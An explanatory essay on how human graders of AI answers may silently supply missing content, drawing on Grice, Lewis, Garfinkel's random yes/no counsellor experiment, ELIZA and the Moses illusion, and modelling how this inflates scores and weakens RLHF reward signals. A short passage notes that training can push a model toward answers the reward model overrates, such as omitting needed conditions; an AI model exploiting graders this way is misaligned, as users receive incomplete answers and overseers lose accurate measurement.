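# How human graders fill in meaning that AI answers lack

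## How readers go beyond the text, and how AI answers are graded

Human raters score or compare the answers that AI systems give. Developers use these judgements to measure how good a system is and to train it towards the answers raters prefer. The score is supposed to reflect the answer, but it depends on how the rater reads the answer. Readers assume that whoever wrote a sentence meant something sensible by it, and they add whatever the sentence needs to make sense. This works well between people and lets them say less. When an AI system leaves something important out of an answer, the same habit could lead a rater to supply the missing content and credit the answer with it.

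### What speakers convey without stating it

The standard account of the habit comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who presented it in lectures at Harvard in 1967. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, starts from the observation that talk is usually a joint effort with some shared purpose. People therefore expect each other to contribute what that purpose requires at that point in the conversation. Grice named this expectation the cooperative principle, and he sorted the more specific rules under it, which he called maxims, into four groups:

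- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- Quality: try to say what is true. Do not say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear. Avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief and be orderly.

Hearers do not merely hope that speakers follow these rules. They presume it, and they use the presumption to work out what a speaker means beyond the words. An implicature is something that a speaker conveys in this way without saying it. In one of Grice's examples a driver stands beside a stranded car and tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol. She replies that there is a garage round the corner. The driver can reason as follows:

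1. She has stated only that a garage exists nearby.
2. Nothing suggests that she has stopped cooperating, so her remark should bear on my problem.
3. A garage that is shut or has no petrol would not help me. Her remark is relevant only if she thinks that this one is, or at least may be, open and selling petrol.
4. She knows that I can work this out, and she has done nothing to stop me.
5. So she means me to understand that I can probably get petrol there.

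Few drivers would go through these steps. Grice requires only that the hearer could reach the conclusion by argument, even if they in fact grasp it by intuition. He also points out that a speaker's words can be true while the implicature is false. For example, the passer-by's sentence is still true if the garage closed an hour ago.

Readers also draw conclusions from what a text omits. Grice imagines a teacher whose reference for a would-be philosopher mentions only excellent English and regular attendance. Any reader concludes that the candidate is no good at philosophy. Suppose an AI answer tells a traveller that she needs no visa, but omits that this holds only for stays under 90 days. The cooperative principle may lead a reader who already knows the rule to take the limit as understood. But a reader who does not know the rule, and who relies on the same principle to assume that the author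 would have mentioned any limit that mattered, will wrongly conclude that there is none.

Listeners can be misled when they fill in what an answer leaves unsaid. Kasmirli (2016), in *Conversational Implicature*, describes how a lawyer in 1966 asked the film producer Samuel Bronston, who was under oath, whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. The lawyer took this to mean that Bronston himself had not, and went on to the next question. But Bronston had kept a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years. A jury convicted him of perjury, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1973, ruling that the questioner must challenge an answer that is true but does not respond to the question. Bronston's reply did convey what the lawyer took from it, but Kasmirli also allows that hearers can find an implicature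 that an utterance does not carry. She therefore treats how implicatures arise separately from how hearers arrive at them.

### Accepting what a sentence takes for granted

Readers also supply background facts. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, observed that some sentences are acceptable only if the people talking already take something for granted (a presupposition). "All Fred's children are asleep" requires that Fred has children. A hearer who didn't know he had any could object, but usually she adds the missing fact to what she takes for granted, and the conversation continues as if everybody had known it all along. Lewis called this accommodation and wrote that "straightway that presupposition springs into existence", within certain limits and only if nobody objects.

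Lewis's evidence is that word order matters. "Fred has children, and all Fred's children are asleep" sounds normal. In "All Fred's children are asleep, and Fred has children", the second half is pointless, because the hearer accepted that Fred has children on hearing the first. In conversation, what people take for granted tends to change so that whatever was said becomes acceptable. Lewis contrasted this with baseball, where a batter who walks to first base after three balls has broken the rules, and the count stays at three.

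Accommodation and implicature arise from the same kind of reasoning. Warstadt (2022), in *Presupposition Triggering Reflects Pragmatic Reasoning About Utterance Utility*, explains accommodation as the listener's reasoning about what the speaker believes they both know, assuming the speaker is trying to say something useful. Questions can also require accommodation. Bender (2024), in *Meaning making with artificial agents, synthetic media, and pollution*, gives the example "When did you stop smoking?", which nobody can answer with a date without accepting that they once smoked. When a search engine or chatbot answers a question based on a false premise, its answer also conveys that premise to the user.

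Even a charitable reader can't fill in every gap in an AI's answer. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studied the messages that AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks in many steps) send back to the person who asked for the work. One reply compared a result with "R07's stated failure mode". R07 was the label the agent's search tool had given a paper, and the requester had never seen that label. A reader can accept that R07 is a source but can't tell which one.

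Grice and Lewis were both describing conversation between people, and their reasoning depends on a speaker who has intentions. Bender argues that readers imagine a mind behind any text in a language they know, even though they cannot check their understanding with its author as they could in conversation. Language researchers writing in The Conversation make the same point with the language model GPT-3, which completed a prompt with the claim that peanut butter and pineapples are a great combination. From a person, that remark would suggest that they had tried it. Prompted with peanut butter and feathers, the model produced an equally fluent claim that both have a nutty flavour. These examples from an early model show how a reader could go wrong, but not how often readers do. Whether people extend the same presumption to a machine as readily as to a person is an empirical question.

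### How raters' choices train a model

Raters either score one answer at a time or compare several answers to the same request. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual forms: a score from 1 to 5 for a single answer, and, for a pair of answers, either a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which forces a choice. Many products also ask their users for a thumbs up or down. For training, developers mostly rely on comparisons, and they commonly record only which answer won. The winner was only judged better than the alternative, and both answers may have been wrong.

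*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used such records to train its InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors first wrote sample answers, which the researchers used to teach GPT-3 to follow instructions. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each prompt; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. From these pairs a second model, the reward model, learned to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. In the last step, the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to score higher. No human labelled anything in this step, so the reward model applied what it had learned from the contractors, including any mistakes, to answers they had never seen.

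Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, set out the mathematics. The usual assumption is that each answer has a hidden reward r, and that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two answers have equal rewards, the predicted probability that a grader will choose either one is 50%. If their rewards differ by 1, the probability is 73% for the higher-scoring answer. The reward model is the set of scores that best fits the recorded choices. The AI model is then trained to produce answers with a high predicted reward, minus a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Liu and colleagues warn that a reward model can be accurate on average and still make a poor target, because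 training will push the AI model toward the kinds of answer that the reward model overrates.

AI models now provide some of these signals alongside human raters, and a program can often check answers in mathematics and code. Liu and colleagues say that human preferences are still necessary where quality is subjective or depends on context. Lambert notes that the balance of human and AI judgements behind the latest models is not public.

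Raters are also rarely the people who wrote the prompts. OpenAI told its contractors to infer as best they could what each prompt's writer had intended, and to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. The researchers acknowledged that a contractor who had only the prompt might misjudge that intention. Newer tests have the same problem. For *UXBench* (2026), a benchmark of user experience with AI assistants, people with more than three years' experience in Chinese call centres judged whether each answer would satisfy the user, guided only by the task instruction. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his book, lists as an open question whether labels from paid workers carry over to end users. Asking raters to read requests charitably is sensible, but it may easily lead them to read the answers charitably too.

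### Repair and inflation

Here, repair means that a reader replaces or completes the content of a text with what a sensible author would have meant. Psychologists who study reading model this as a guess about what the writer probably intended. Repair is silent when the reader does not notice doing it. Inflation is the amount by which a score exceeds what the text would earn without the rater's additions.

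The possible effect of repair is easier to see if we separate an answer's content from what a rater takes from it and what the user would take from it. Suppose raters mark 100 answers as acceptable or not. Seventy are complete, and the other 30 omit a condition the user needs, such as the 90-day limit on the visa-free stay. Raters supply the missing condition themselves in 20 of those 30, and users would supply it in 8.

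| Judged by | Complete answers that pass | Incomplete answers that pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text alone | 70 | 0 of 30 | 70 |
| What users take from it | 70 | 8 of 30 | 78 |
| What raters take from it | 70 | 20 of 30 | 90 |

Inflation is 20 points when measured against the text and 12 points when measured against use. The 12-point figure matters more for most purposes, because the harm comes from additions that raters make and users do not. If users fill in an answer the same way raters do, and do so correctly, no one is harmed, and a strict grader who passed only 70 answers would understate the system's usefulness by 8 points. Such a grader would also fail the passer-by's remark about the garage.

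The 12 is a net figure. If raters complete all 8 of the answers that users can complete, then 12 of the 20 approved answers don't work for users. If raters complete only 6 of those 8, then 14 approved answers don't work for users, and raters have rejected 2 that would have. Inflation against use can also be zero or negative. Raters may know more about the subject than the user does, but the user knows her own circumstances and can sometimes supply a condition that no rater would think of.

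When raters fill in what answers leave out, they also make systems look more alike than they are. Suppose one system gives 70 complete answers out of 100 and a better one gives 85. If raters fill in two thirds of each system's incomplete answers, they approve 90 answers from the first and 95 from the second, which shrinks a real difference of 15 points to 5.

Something similar can happen in training. The formula for preferences uses only the difference between two rewards, so a rater's generosity cancels out if it applies equally to every answer. Repair helps only the incomplete answer, so it shrinks the difference. Suppose that raters who read strictly would prefer a complete answer to an incomplete one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. If two thirds of raters instead supply the missing condition without noticing, see no difference between the answers, and pick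 at random, the complete answer wins only 58% of the time, and the reward model learns a difference of about 0.31. Training would then reward the model much less for stating the condition, and might even reward leaving it out if raters also like brevity.

### What would count as evidence

These numbers are invented. To show that silent repair raised a real score, a study has to establish four things:

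1. The needed content is absent from the answer, and from everything else that the user has seen.
2. The rater supplies it.
3. The rater does not notice having supplied it.
4. The score rises as a result.

It is easiest to establish that an answer lacks something. Jiang and colleagues, for example, had an AI model list the questions a requester would need answered to understand a reply, then look for each answer in the reply and in the material the requester already had. They counted a gap when the model could not quote a passage that answered the question. To find out whether a rater has filled a gap, researchers can ask the rater to paraphrase the answer, or ask a question that depends on the missing condition. Testing whether filling the gap raises the score is harder and requires a comparison, such as a second group of raters who grade the same answers but are told not to fill in anything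 missing.

The requirement that the rater not notice the gap affects the remedy. A rater who notices the gap and forgives it has judged how much it matters, and clearer instructions can change that judgement, but a rater who sees no gap will believe he is already following the instructions.

People can notice gaps. By Jiang and colleagues' measure, 54% of 480 replies from eight AI models failed the requester, mostly because they referred to things the requester had never seen. Five human annotators, given only what the requester knew, read 300 replies and marked the passages that stopped them. They agreed fairly well on which replies failed, with a kappa of 0.63, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement. They also spent longer on the replies that most of them failed, a median of 85 seconds against 50. So readers do not always repair gaps, at least when they are asked to look for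 them and the gaps are opaque labels like R07. A missing visa condition leaves no strange word on the page to notice. Even in this study, a majority of annotators passed 29% of the replies in which an AI model had found exactly one gap. They may have filled those gaps without noticing, or the AI model may have been too strict. The study was not about silent repair, and its figures fit either explanation.

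Raters can also approve a bad answer without filling in what it lacks, and most of the difficulty in this subject comes from telling the causes of approval apart. A rater may not have checked the answer. Someone who only skimmed it could not state the missing condition if asked, and should approve an answer with a wrong condition about as readily as one with no condition. How much raters check depends partly on the task. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that raters' overall scores reflected specific errors more closely when they had first looked for those errors than when they had judged only overall quality.

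A rater may give an answer a high score because they like its style. The same study found that raters preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem. A preference for length or polish should raise the scores of complete and incomplete answers alike, and rewording an answer without changing its content should change its score. Some raters give high scores to whatever they read, which should also raise the scores of all answers.

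Alternatively, a rater may lack the knowledge to see that anything is missing. This is hard to tell apart from silent repair, since in both cases the rater passes the answer and reports no gap. But raters who know the subject should catch more of the incomplete answers if ignorance is the cause, and may catch fewer if repair is, because a reader has to know the missing condition to supply it.

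## Random yes/no answers and the ELIZA program

Whether an answer lacks something its reader needs is usually a matter of judgement, but it was certain in the experiments of the American sociologist Harold Garfinkel, because he fixed the answers before anyone had asked a question. He first tried this in 1946, while teaching in Atlanta, and the version he ran in the late 1950s became well known through his book *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967). *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures* (Garfinkel, 2019), a 1959 conference paper published in full only 60 years later, describes the same experiment.

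### A counsellor who answered at random

Ten undergraduates were told that a psychiatry department was exploring new ways of advising people on personal problems. Each met an experimenter who posed as a student counsellor in training. The undergraduate described a serious problem, then asked questions through a microphone while the counsellor sat in the next room and answered only yes or no. After each answer, the undergraduate pulled a plug from the wall so the counsellor could not hear, and recorded comments on tape before asking the next question. The order of the answers came from a table of random numbers and was fixed in advance, so the answers had no connection to anyone's problem.

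All ten students got through at least ten questions without difficulty, and all could say afterwards what advice they had received. Garfinkel printed two of the transcripts. One student was Jewish, had been dating a non-Jewish girl for two months and suspected that his father disliked it. The other was falling behind in his physics degree. Their first nine answers were identical:

| Answer | The student with the girlfriend asked | The physics student asked |
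|---|---|---|
| 1. No | Should I go on dating her? | Should I change my major? |
| 2. Yes | Should I discuss it further with my father? | Can I get a physics degree, given that I must take nuclear physics? |
| 3. Yes | Should I date her if he agrees only to be a good father? | Can I improve my study habits? |
| 4. Yes | Should my mother talk to him? | Do I have enough incentive? |
| 5. No | Should I tell her about the trouble at home? | Can I study successfully at home? |
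| 6. No | If we marry, should I ask her to convert? | Should I study at school every evening? |
| 7. Yes | Should we raise our children in a neutral religion? | Should I study in the campus library? |
| 8. No | Should we move away from our parents? | Can I develop good enough study habits? |
| 9. No | Should we tell our children about the difference, or let them think we always shared a religion? | Do you still believe I can get a physics degree? |

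The second and third answers the physics student received contradict the ninth and eighth, respectively. He did not object to the change but built it into his ninth question, asking whether the counsellor, if he thought the study habits were out of reach, still believed in the degree. This treats the counsellor as a person who has thought further and may have revised his view. The counsellor then told him that he should quit school, that he would get a commission in the Air Force, and that he would never get a degree in anything. The student planned to leave, take the commission somehow, and work as an inventor, which he had always felt did not require a degree. His summary did not mention the library. He also did not accept every answer, since he still thought he would do better in mathematics than in physics.

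The other student's ninth question offered two alternatives, so "no" did not answer it. He took the "no" as advice to tell the children, and agreed because they would find out anyway. When an answer surprised him, he assumed the counsellor did not know his father well enough.

Garfinkel explained this with the documentary method of interpretation, an idea from the sociologist Karl Mannheim. A listener treats each remark as evidence of an underlying pattern, here the counsellor's considered advice, and then uses the pattern to interpret the next remark. When answers contradicted each other, students kept the pattern by deciding that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime or changed his mind, or that they themselves had phrased the question badly.

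Students made many of these repairs without noticing. One who asked whether he should come to school every night after supper to study, and heard "no", reported that the counsellor had said he shouldn't come to school and study. Garfinkel called such reports very common, and wrote that all the students were surprised at how much of the advice they had contributed themselves. But the student with the girlfriend had partly noticed. He said afterwards that the conversation seemed one-sided because he was doing it all, and that he had mostly heard what he wanted to hear. Even so, he thought the counsellor had understood his situation.

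Some students suspected a trick. Their suspicion faded when the answers made good sense, and it was least likely to last when the answers agreed with what they already thought. Suspicion was a poor safeguard, because the students themselves supplied the sense that reassured them. Many who suspected something still found sense in the answers.

The experiment had no control group of students who received genuine answers to the same kinds of question, or who knew beforehand that the answers were random. Nobody scored the advice. The findings are a list of observations about ten people, with words like "typically" and "many" instead of counts. Politeness towards the counsellor might explain why the students kept going, but it is a weaker explanation for the detailed reasoning they recorded with the intercom unplugged. Some scholars of Garfinkel's work hold that the effort of making sense of the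 answers left participants more satisfied. That would be close to inflation, but showing it would require a comparison with real advice.

### How ELIZA produced its replies

A few years later, users of the computer program ELIZA were in a similar position. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. The user typed a sentence, and the program typed a reply. In *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Shrager (2024) argues that Weizenbaum set out to build a platform for research on how people interpret and misinterpret what they read in conversation with a machine, rather than a chatbot.

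The rules for replying were in a separate file called a script. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a therapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who encourages patients to talk by turning their own statements back to them. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, describes the procedure:

1. The program scans the sentence from left to right for keywords. If it finds several, it prefers the one with the highest rank.
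2. It looks for a pattern, listed under that keyword, that fits the sentence. In the pattern (0 YOU 0 ME), each 0 stands for any number of words. The pattern splits "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me".
3. It builds a reply from a rule that belongs to the pattern. The rule (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU) inserts the third piece, and the program prints "What makes you think I hate you".
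4. If there is no keyword, it prints a remark without content, such as "Please go on", or sometimes returns to something from earlier in the conversation.

The program would treat any other word in place of "hate" the same way. Weizenbaum compared it to a foreigner who hears someone say they are unhappy, understands only the words "I am" and, to seem sympathetic, asks how long they have been unhappy.

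Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without losing credibility. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the cooperative principle leads her to assume that he has some purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum insisted that users themselves supplied this assumption, as well as the knowledge and insight they credited to the program.

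People who only read a conversation with ELIZA may also supply some of its meaning. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) reprinted his sample dialogue, in which a user talks about a boyfriend, a mother and a father. He then told his readers that any continuity they had found was an illusion, since every reply except the last responded only to the sentence just before it. These readers were closer to raters than Garfinkel's students were, because they had no problem of their own at stake. But Weizenbaum did not test them, and some of the continuity may have come from editing. Berry and Ciston (2024), in *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, compared the dialogue with archived versions and found that someone had tidied it before publication. They think Weizenbaum probably drew on more than one conversation.

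Weizenbaum also told users to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, to pretend they were talking to one, and never to leave that role. When users did leave it, the replies quickly got worse. Some of the apparent belief in the program may therefore have been users following these instructions.

### Delusion or joint work

Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for a long time and knew it was a machine, but after typing a few sentences to it, she asked him to leave the room. In 1967 he took this as a sign of how well the program maintained an illusion of understanding. By 1976 his view was harsher. In a passage that Berry and Ciston quote, he wrote that very short exposures to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Writers now call this the ELIZA effect, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described as reading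 far more understanding into computer-generated text than is warranted.

The secretary's request is weak evidence of delusion. People also want privacy when they write in a diary, and they do not believe that the diary understands them.

Garfinkel, who worked on ELIZA with some of Weizenbaum's collaborators while at Harvard in 1967 and 1968, took a different view. In a recorded meeting in March 1968, he argued that the program supplies one half of an exchange, and that nobody can understand what it is doing until "the other violinist", the user, joins in and supplies the rest. Garfinkel thought people make sense of each other in the same way, so he regarded the resulting meaning as real, not as a mistake.

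This depended on what Garfinkel called trust conditions. Each person in a conversation assumes that the other is following the same rules and making the same assumption about them. Each also treats the other as competent until shown otherwise, and lets an unclear remark pass, expecting later ones to clarify it. ELIZA could not meet these conditions. According to Garfinkel, its users did extra work to make up for that and came away more invested in the conversation.

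Garfinkel and Weizenbaum both thought that users supplied the meaning. Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 2.3*, notes that the anthropologist Lucy Suchman reads the yes/no experiment as support for Weizenbaum, because there too the appearance of intelligence comes from the audience's work. But the two accounts suggest different predictions. On Weizenbaum's account, users are deluded about the machine, so explaining how it works should end the effect. On Garfinkel's, they are applying their ordinary habits of conversation, and the effect may survive the explanation. Two cases favour Garfinkel's account, though neither was a proper test. The secretary knew she was talking to a program, and some of Garfinkel's students went on seeing sense in the answers despite their suspicions.

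The ELIZA effect is attributing understanding to a machine, whereas repair is attributing content to a text that lacks it. A reader can do either without the other, so a rater with no illusions about AI might still fill in meaning missing from an AI's answers.

### When people stop making sense of a machine

On Garfinkel's account, trust conditions do not last indefinitely, and people may judge their partner incompetent and give up after several failed attempts at repair. Weizenbaum described the same limit, but added that a puzzling reply may at first improve the user's opinion of the partner, because the user thinks of a more complicated reason for it. That good opinion collapses only when the explanations become too elaborate or contradict each other. Neither man measured how many failures this takes.

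Wardrip-Fruin found as a teenager that playing with ELIZA soon destroyed the illusion. If a user typed that the program was going to repeat his words as a question, it did so. He argues that the students in Garfinkel's experiment were protected from such a breakdown because the counsellor could answer only yes or no. He thinks even the few stock replies of a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy, would soon have led to too many answers that did not fit. He also cites the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who observed that many more users avoided questions that would confuse ELIZA than tried to expose it. A rater who receives a finished answer cannot help the program in this way.

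Garfinkel planned research that could have filled some of these gaps. In a 1966 grant proposal to the US Air Force, he pointed out that a researcher studying conversations with a program knows exactly which rules produce its replies, while the user does not. He suggested varying what users believed about their partner, for example whether it was a person or a machine.

In the surviving trials from 1969, Garfinkel and his student William Korn deliberately made trouble for LYRIC, a program designed to teach physics and mathematics to college students, at the University of California, Los Angeles. Garfinkel typed little but "uh", "um" and assurances that he was thinking, until the program printed "MACHINE DOWN". Korn answered its questions with the words of a Beatles song, and it eventually printed an apology and ended the session. They also wrote a script that replied "Your what?" whenever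 the user typed "my", and two more that made the replies random. Fifteen runs remain in Garfinkel's archive, and the work probably stopped when he failed to get further funding. Because the program often broke down first, the runs provide little evidence of how long a person would have continued.

Garfinkel noted on one printout that having such a conversation for the first time, without knowing what comes next, differs from inspecting the "docile" text it leaves behind. His students and ELIZA's users were having the conversation, while raters usually inspect the text afterward. The two students who received the same nine answers show that an answer's meaning can come wholly from the person who receives it. But the students knew their own problems in detail, while a rater usually has only a stranger's prompt.

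The answers also differ in how much they state. A bare "yes" leaves the listener to supply nearly all the meaning and gives him little to find wrong, whereas an AI answer of several paragraphs states a great deal and may omit one condition. A student who found sense in the advice might still have given the counsellor a poor mark. To find out whether filling in meaning raised the marks, Garfinkel would have needed a second group who received a real counsellor's yes or no, and he would have needed both groups to score the advice.

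## Sentences that readers correct without noticing

Garfinkel could not check whether his students read the counsellor's answers correctly, because the answers were random and had no correct reading. Psychologists who study reading use single sentences with one known fault, so they can count how often readers correct the fault, ask whether they noticed it, and try to stop them from correcting it. Their participants answered questions about the sentences or reworded them, but did not grade them. The experiments are therefore evidence about whether readers supply content and notice doing so, but not about whether this raises a score.

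### The Moses illusion

People usually answer "two" to the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", even when they know that in the Bible Noah took the animals. The psychologists Erickson and Mattson described this in 1981, and it became known as the Moses illusion. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002) tabulates their results. In their first experiment, people answered 52.3% of the faulty questions as if nothing were wrong, though there were only four such questions. When Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements for people to judge true or false, the figure was 26.5%.

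People make these errors even when they know the facts. Erickson and Mattson checked whether participants knew the facts and left out the questions where they did not. The wrong name has to refer to someone similar to the right person. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament leaders, and people are much less likely to miss the error if the question names Nixon.

### Telling people to read literally

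Reder and Kusbit (1991) tried to prevent the illusion with instructions. In one condition, they asked people to take each question literally and reply "can't say" if it contained a wrong term. In the other, they asked people to ignore wrong terms and answer the intended question. According to Büttner's table, people with the literal instruction still missed between 24% and 35% of the faults across five experiments. The other condition gives no rate to compare this with, since overlooking faults was the task, so the design doesn't show how much the literal instruction reduced errors.

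Reder and Kusbit also tested why people miss the fault. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, review the explanations they rejected:

- People notice "Moses" but politely answer the question that was meant. In that case, reporting faults should be easier than ignoring them. In fact people were slower and made more errors when they had to report them.
- People skip the word. But when they read one word at a time, they spent, if anything, longer on the wrong word when they missed the fault than when they caught it.
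- People fail to recall the relevant fact. Studying the facts beforehand made them faster and better at answering, but no better at catching faults.

Reder and Kusbit concluded that readers compare a question with what they remember and accept a match that is close enough. Their evidence counts against the idea that readers notice a fault in the question and forgive it. It does not rule out that readers interpret the question charitably without noticing the fault, which is the case that matters for silent repair.

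Kamas and colleagues then tested whether people could do better if they tried harder. Some participants only had to press a button for "distorted" or "normal", without answering the questions. They caught 62% of the faulty questions, compared with 40% for people who also had to answer. But they also rejected more of the sound questions (11% compared with 5%), and their higher score came partly from having no "don't know" option. They missed 38% of the faults, compared with 37% for the other group. A statistical analysis that accounted for people's general readiness to object showed no reliable gain in their ability to tell faulty questions from sound ones.

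Printing the critical word in capitals, as in "MOSES", helped a little. People missed 25% of the faults with capitals and 34% without. This time they got better at spotting faults, but they also became more willing to object to any question with a capitalised word. *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* reports a similar trade-off. When the typeface was hard to read, people caught more faulty questions but gave fewer correct answers to a sound question.

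A warning to read strictly could therefore lower the scores of good answers as well as bad ones. A test of such a warning needs to include answers without errors. Otherwise, graders who have only become more suspicious will seem to be reading more accurately.

More time also helps only partly. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, told 100 people that some questions were impossible to answer and showed them an example. Participants first had five seconds to answer each question while remembering a pattern of crosses, then answered it again with no time limit. They caught 20.4% of the faulty questions on the first try and 35.9% on the second. Their final answers to the sound questions were 92% correct.

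However, even under time pressure, people who missed a fault were less confident in their answers than people usually are on sound questions, so they had apparently registered something about the fault. Asking graders how sure they are might therefore reveal some of the repairs that don't show in their scores.

### Paraphrases that put a sentence right

A paraphrase shows what a reader took a sentence to say, which an answer of "two" does not. In *Pragmatic Normalization*, the psychologist Samuel Fillenbaum (1974) asked people to reword sentences without improving them or making them more sensible. Some were odd, such as the threat "Don't print that or I won't sue you", which people often turned into an ordinary threat to sue if the other person did print it. They also rearranged events, so that a man who "dressed and had a bath" took his bath first.

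Fillenbaum then had people compare their paraphrases with the originals and look for even a slight difference in meaning. In many cases they reported none. This is better evidence of silent repair than the Moses illusion, because the paraphrases record what readers put in place of the original, and readers missed the change even when they looked for one. They made these changes despite being told not to improve the sentences. But sentences with two negatives are hard to follow, so some readers may never have worked out what the threat literally said.

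### Weighing a slip against an absurd meaning

*Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation* (Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi, 2013) explains such corrections as reasonable guesses. The researchers gave people sentences like "The mother gave the candle the daughter", which literally means that the candle received the daughter. Readers then answered a question, such as whether the daughter received something. Anyone who said yes had read the sentence as "gave the candle to the daughter". According to MIT News, the researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

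Readers corrected sentences much more often when the repair took one word than when it took two. *Language processing over a noisy channel* (Gibson, 2016) reports that if adding or removing one small word would make a sentence sensible, readers took it literally 56.1% of the time, and so corrected it about 44% of the time. If the repair took two words, such as changing "The ball kicked the girl" to "The ball was kicked by the girl", they took the sentence literally 93.4% of the time.

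Readers also corrected a missing word more readily than an extra one. They took sentences literally 46.0% of the time when the writer might have dropped a word and 66.1% of the time when the writer might have added one. Gibson and his co-authors expected this because a sentence has only a few words to drop, but a writer could add any word in the language, so any particular addition is less likely.

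These were small slips. An AI answer that omits a 90-day limit on a visa-free stay lacks a whole clause, which is hard to explain as a slip. A grader who supplies the limit is probably relying on the cooperative principle or on what he knows about visas, so we can't assume the 44% applies to such omissions.

The theory behind the experiment goes back to Claude Shannon's work of 1948 on sending messages through a noisy channel, one that may alter them on the way. The receiver has to infer what the sender sent. For a reader, the rule is:

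P(intended | perceived) ∝ P(intended) × P(intended → perceived)

The left side is the probability that the writer intended a sentence, given the sentence the reader sees, and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(intended) is the prior, which is how likely the reader would think the writer was to mean that sentence before seeing anything. The last term is the probability that the intended sentence would be garbled into the one on the page. To compare two readings, the reader multiplies the two terms for each reading, then divides each product by their sum.

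Suppose a reader thinks this writer would mean the sensible sentence 999 times in 1,000. Suppose also that the sensible sentence has a 1% chance of being garbled into the absurd one, and that an absurd sentence the writer meant has a 99% chance of coming out as written.

| | The daughter received the candle | The candle received the daughter |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Chance of these words appearing | 0.01 | 0.99 |
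| Product | 0.00999 | 0.00099 |
| Share of the total | 91% | 9% |

The correction gets about 91% of the weight because, although a slip is unlikely, an absurd meaning is even less likely. If the reader instead thinks this writer means the absurd sentence one time in five, the priors become 0.8 and 0.2, the products become 0.008 and 0.198, and the correction gets only about 4%. The words and the chance of a slip are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the reader's opinion of the writer.

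So readers repair a sentence more when they trust its author to mean something sensible, but less when they trust the author to choose the right words. In the first example, cutting the chance of a slip from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the weight on the correction from 91% to 50%.

Gibson and colleagues tested both effects by changing the other sentences that people read during the experiment. The results for sentences that needed one small change were:

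| Other sentences in the experiment | Read literally | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly plausible and well formed | 56.1% | 43.9% |
| Many with missing, extra or swapped words | 42.7% | 57.3% |
| Many with absurd meanings | 72.6% | 27.4% |

Readers made more corrections if they had seen many slips, and fewer if they had seen many absurd meanings. Other researchers have found the same with the Moses illusion. People catch more faulty questions when such questions are common.

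Beliefs about the speaker have a similar effect. In later experiments by Gibson's team, listeners heard the same speakers with and without a foreign accent. Gibson reports about 20% more corrected readings with the accent for sentences like the one about the candle, but no significant difference for "The ball kicked the girl". The team attributes the increase to listeners expecting more slips from someone speaking a foreign language.

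AI answers rarely contain grammatical errors, which should make graders less inclined to correct them. How much they correct should then depend largely on how sensible they think the system is, which researchers have to measure separately. *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* also counts the reader's wandering attention as a source of noise, so a tired grader who suspects he misread something has reason to settle on the plausible reading.

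Readers in the 2013 experiments answered questions only about meaning, so the results did not establish whether they noticed their corrections. The experiments also did not compare readers who were told to read literally with readers who were not. Roger Levy, who developed an earlier version of the theory, thought that people make many such corrections without being aware of them, as when someone misses a typo but understands the sentence as intended.

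### Reading that never registers the error

A reader might also answer, without inferring anything, that the daughter received the candle. Psychologists call this good-enough processing, or shallow reading. The reader takes in "mother", "gave", "candle" and "daughter", settles on the event that usually connects them, and does not check the grammar. Büttner lists a 1993 experiment in which Barton and Sanford asked people where to bury the "surviving dead" of an accident, and only 23% objected. In another of their experiments, between 26% and 46% noticed that they were being asked to bury survivors when the accident was a plane crash, compared with between 73% and 93% when it was a bicycle crash. Burials fit a plane crash well enough that many readers did not check the wording.

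A shallow reader and a reader who silently infers what the author meant may both pass a bad answer and report nothing wrong. The shallow reader hasn't repaired the answer by adding meaning, so the two should need different remedies. Shallow readers need more time or a stronger reason to be careful. Readers who infer the author's meaning should become stricter if they learn that the author often means absurd things.

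The two accounts make different predictions about which sentences people will correct. *Rational Sentence Interpretation in Mandarin Chinese* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that the implausible English sentences in the 2013 study can all be made by swapping two nouns. A reader who ignored word order should therefore correct them all equally often. But people corrected fewer than 10% of the sentences like "The ball kicked the girl" and between 30% and 50% of the others, which favours the inference account.

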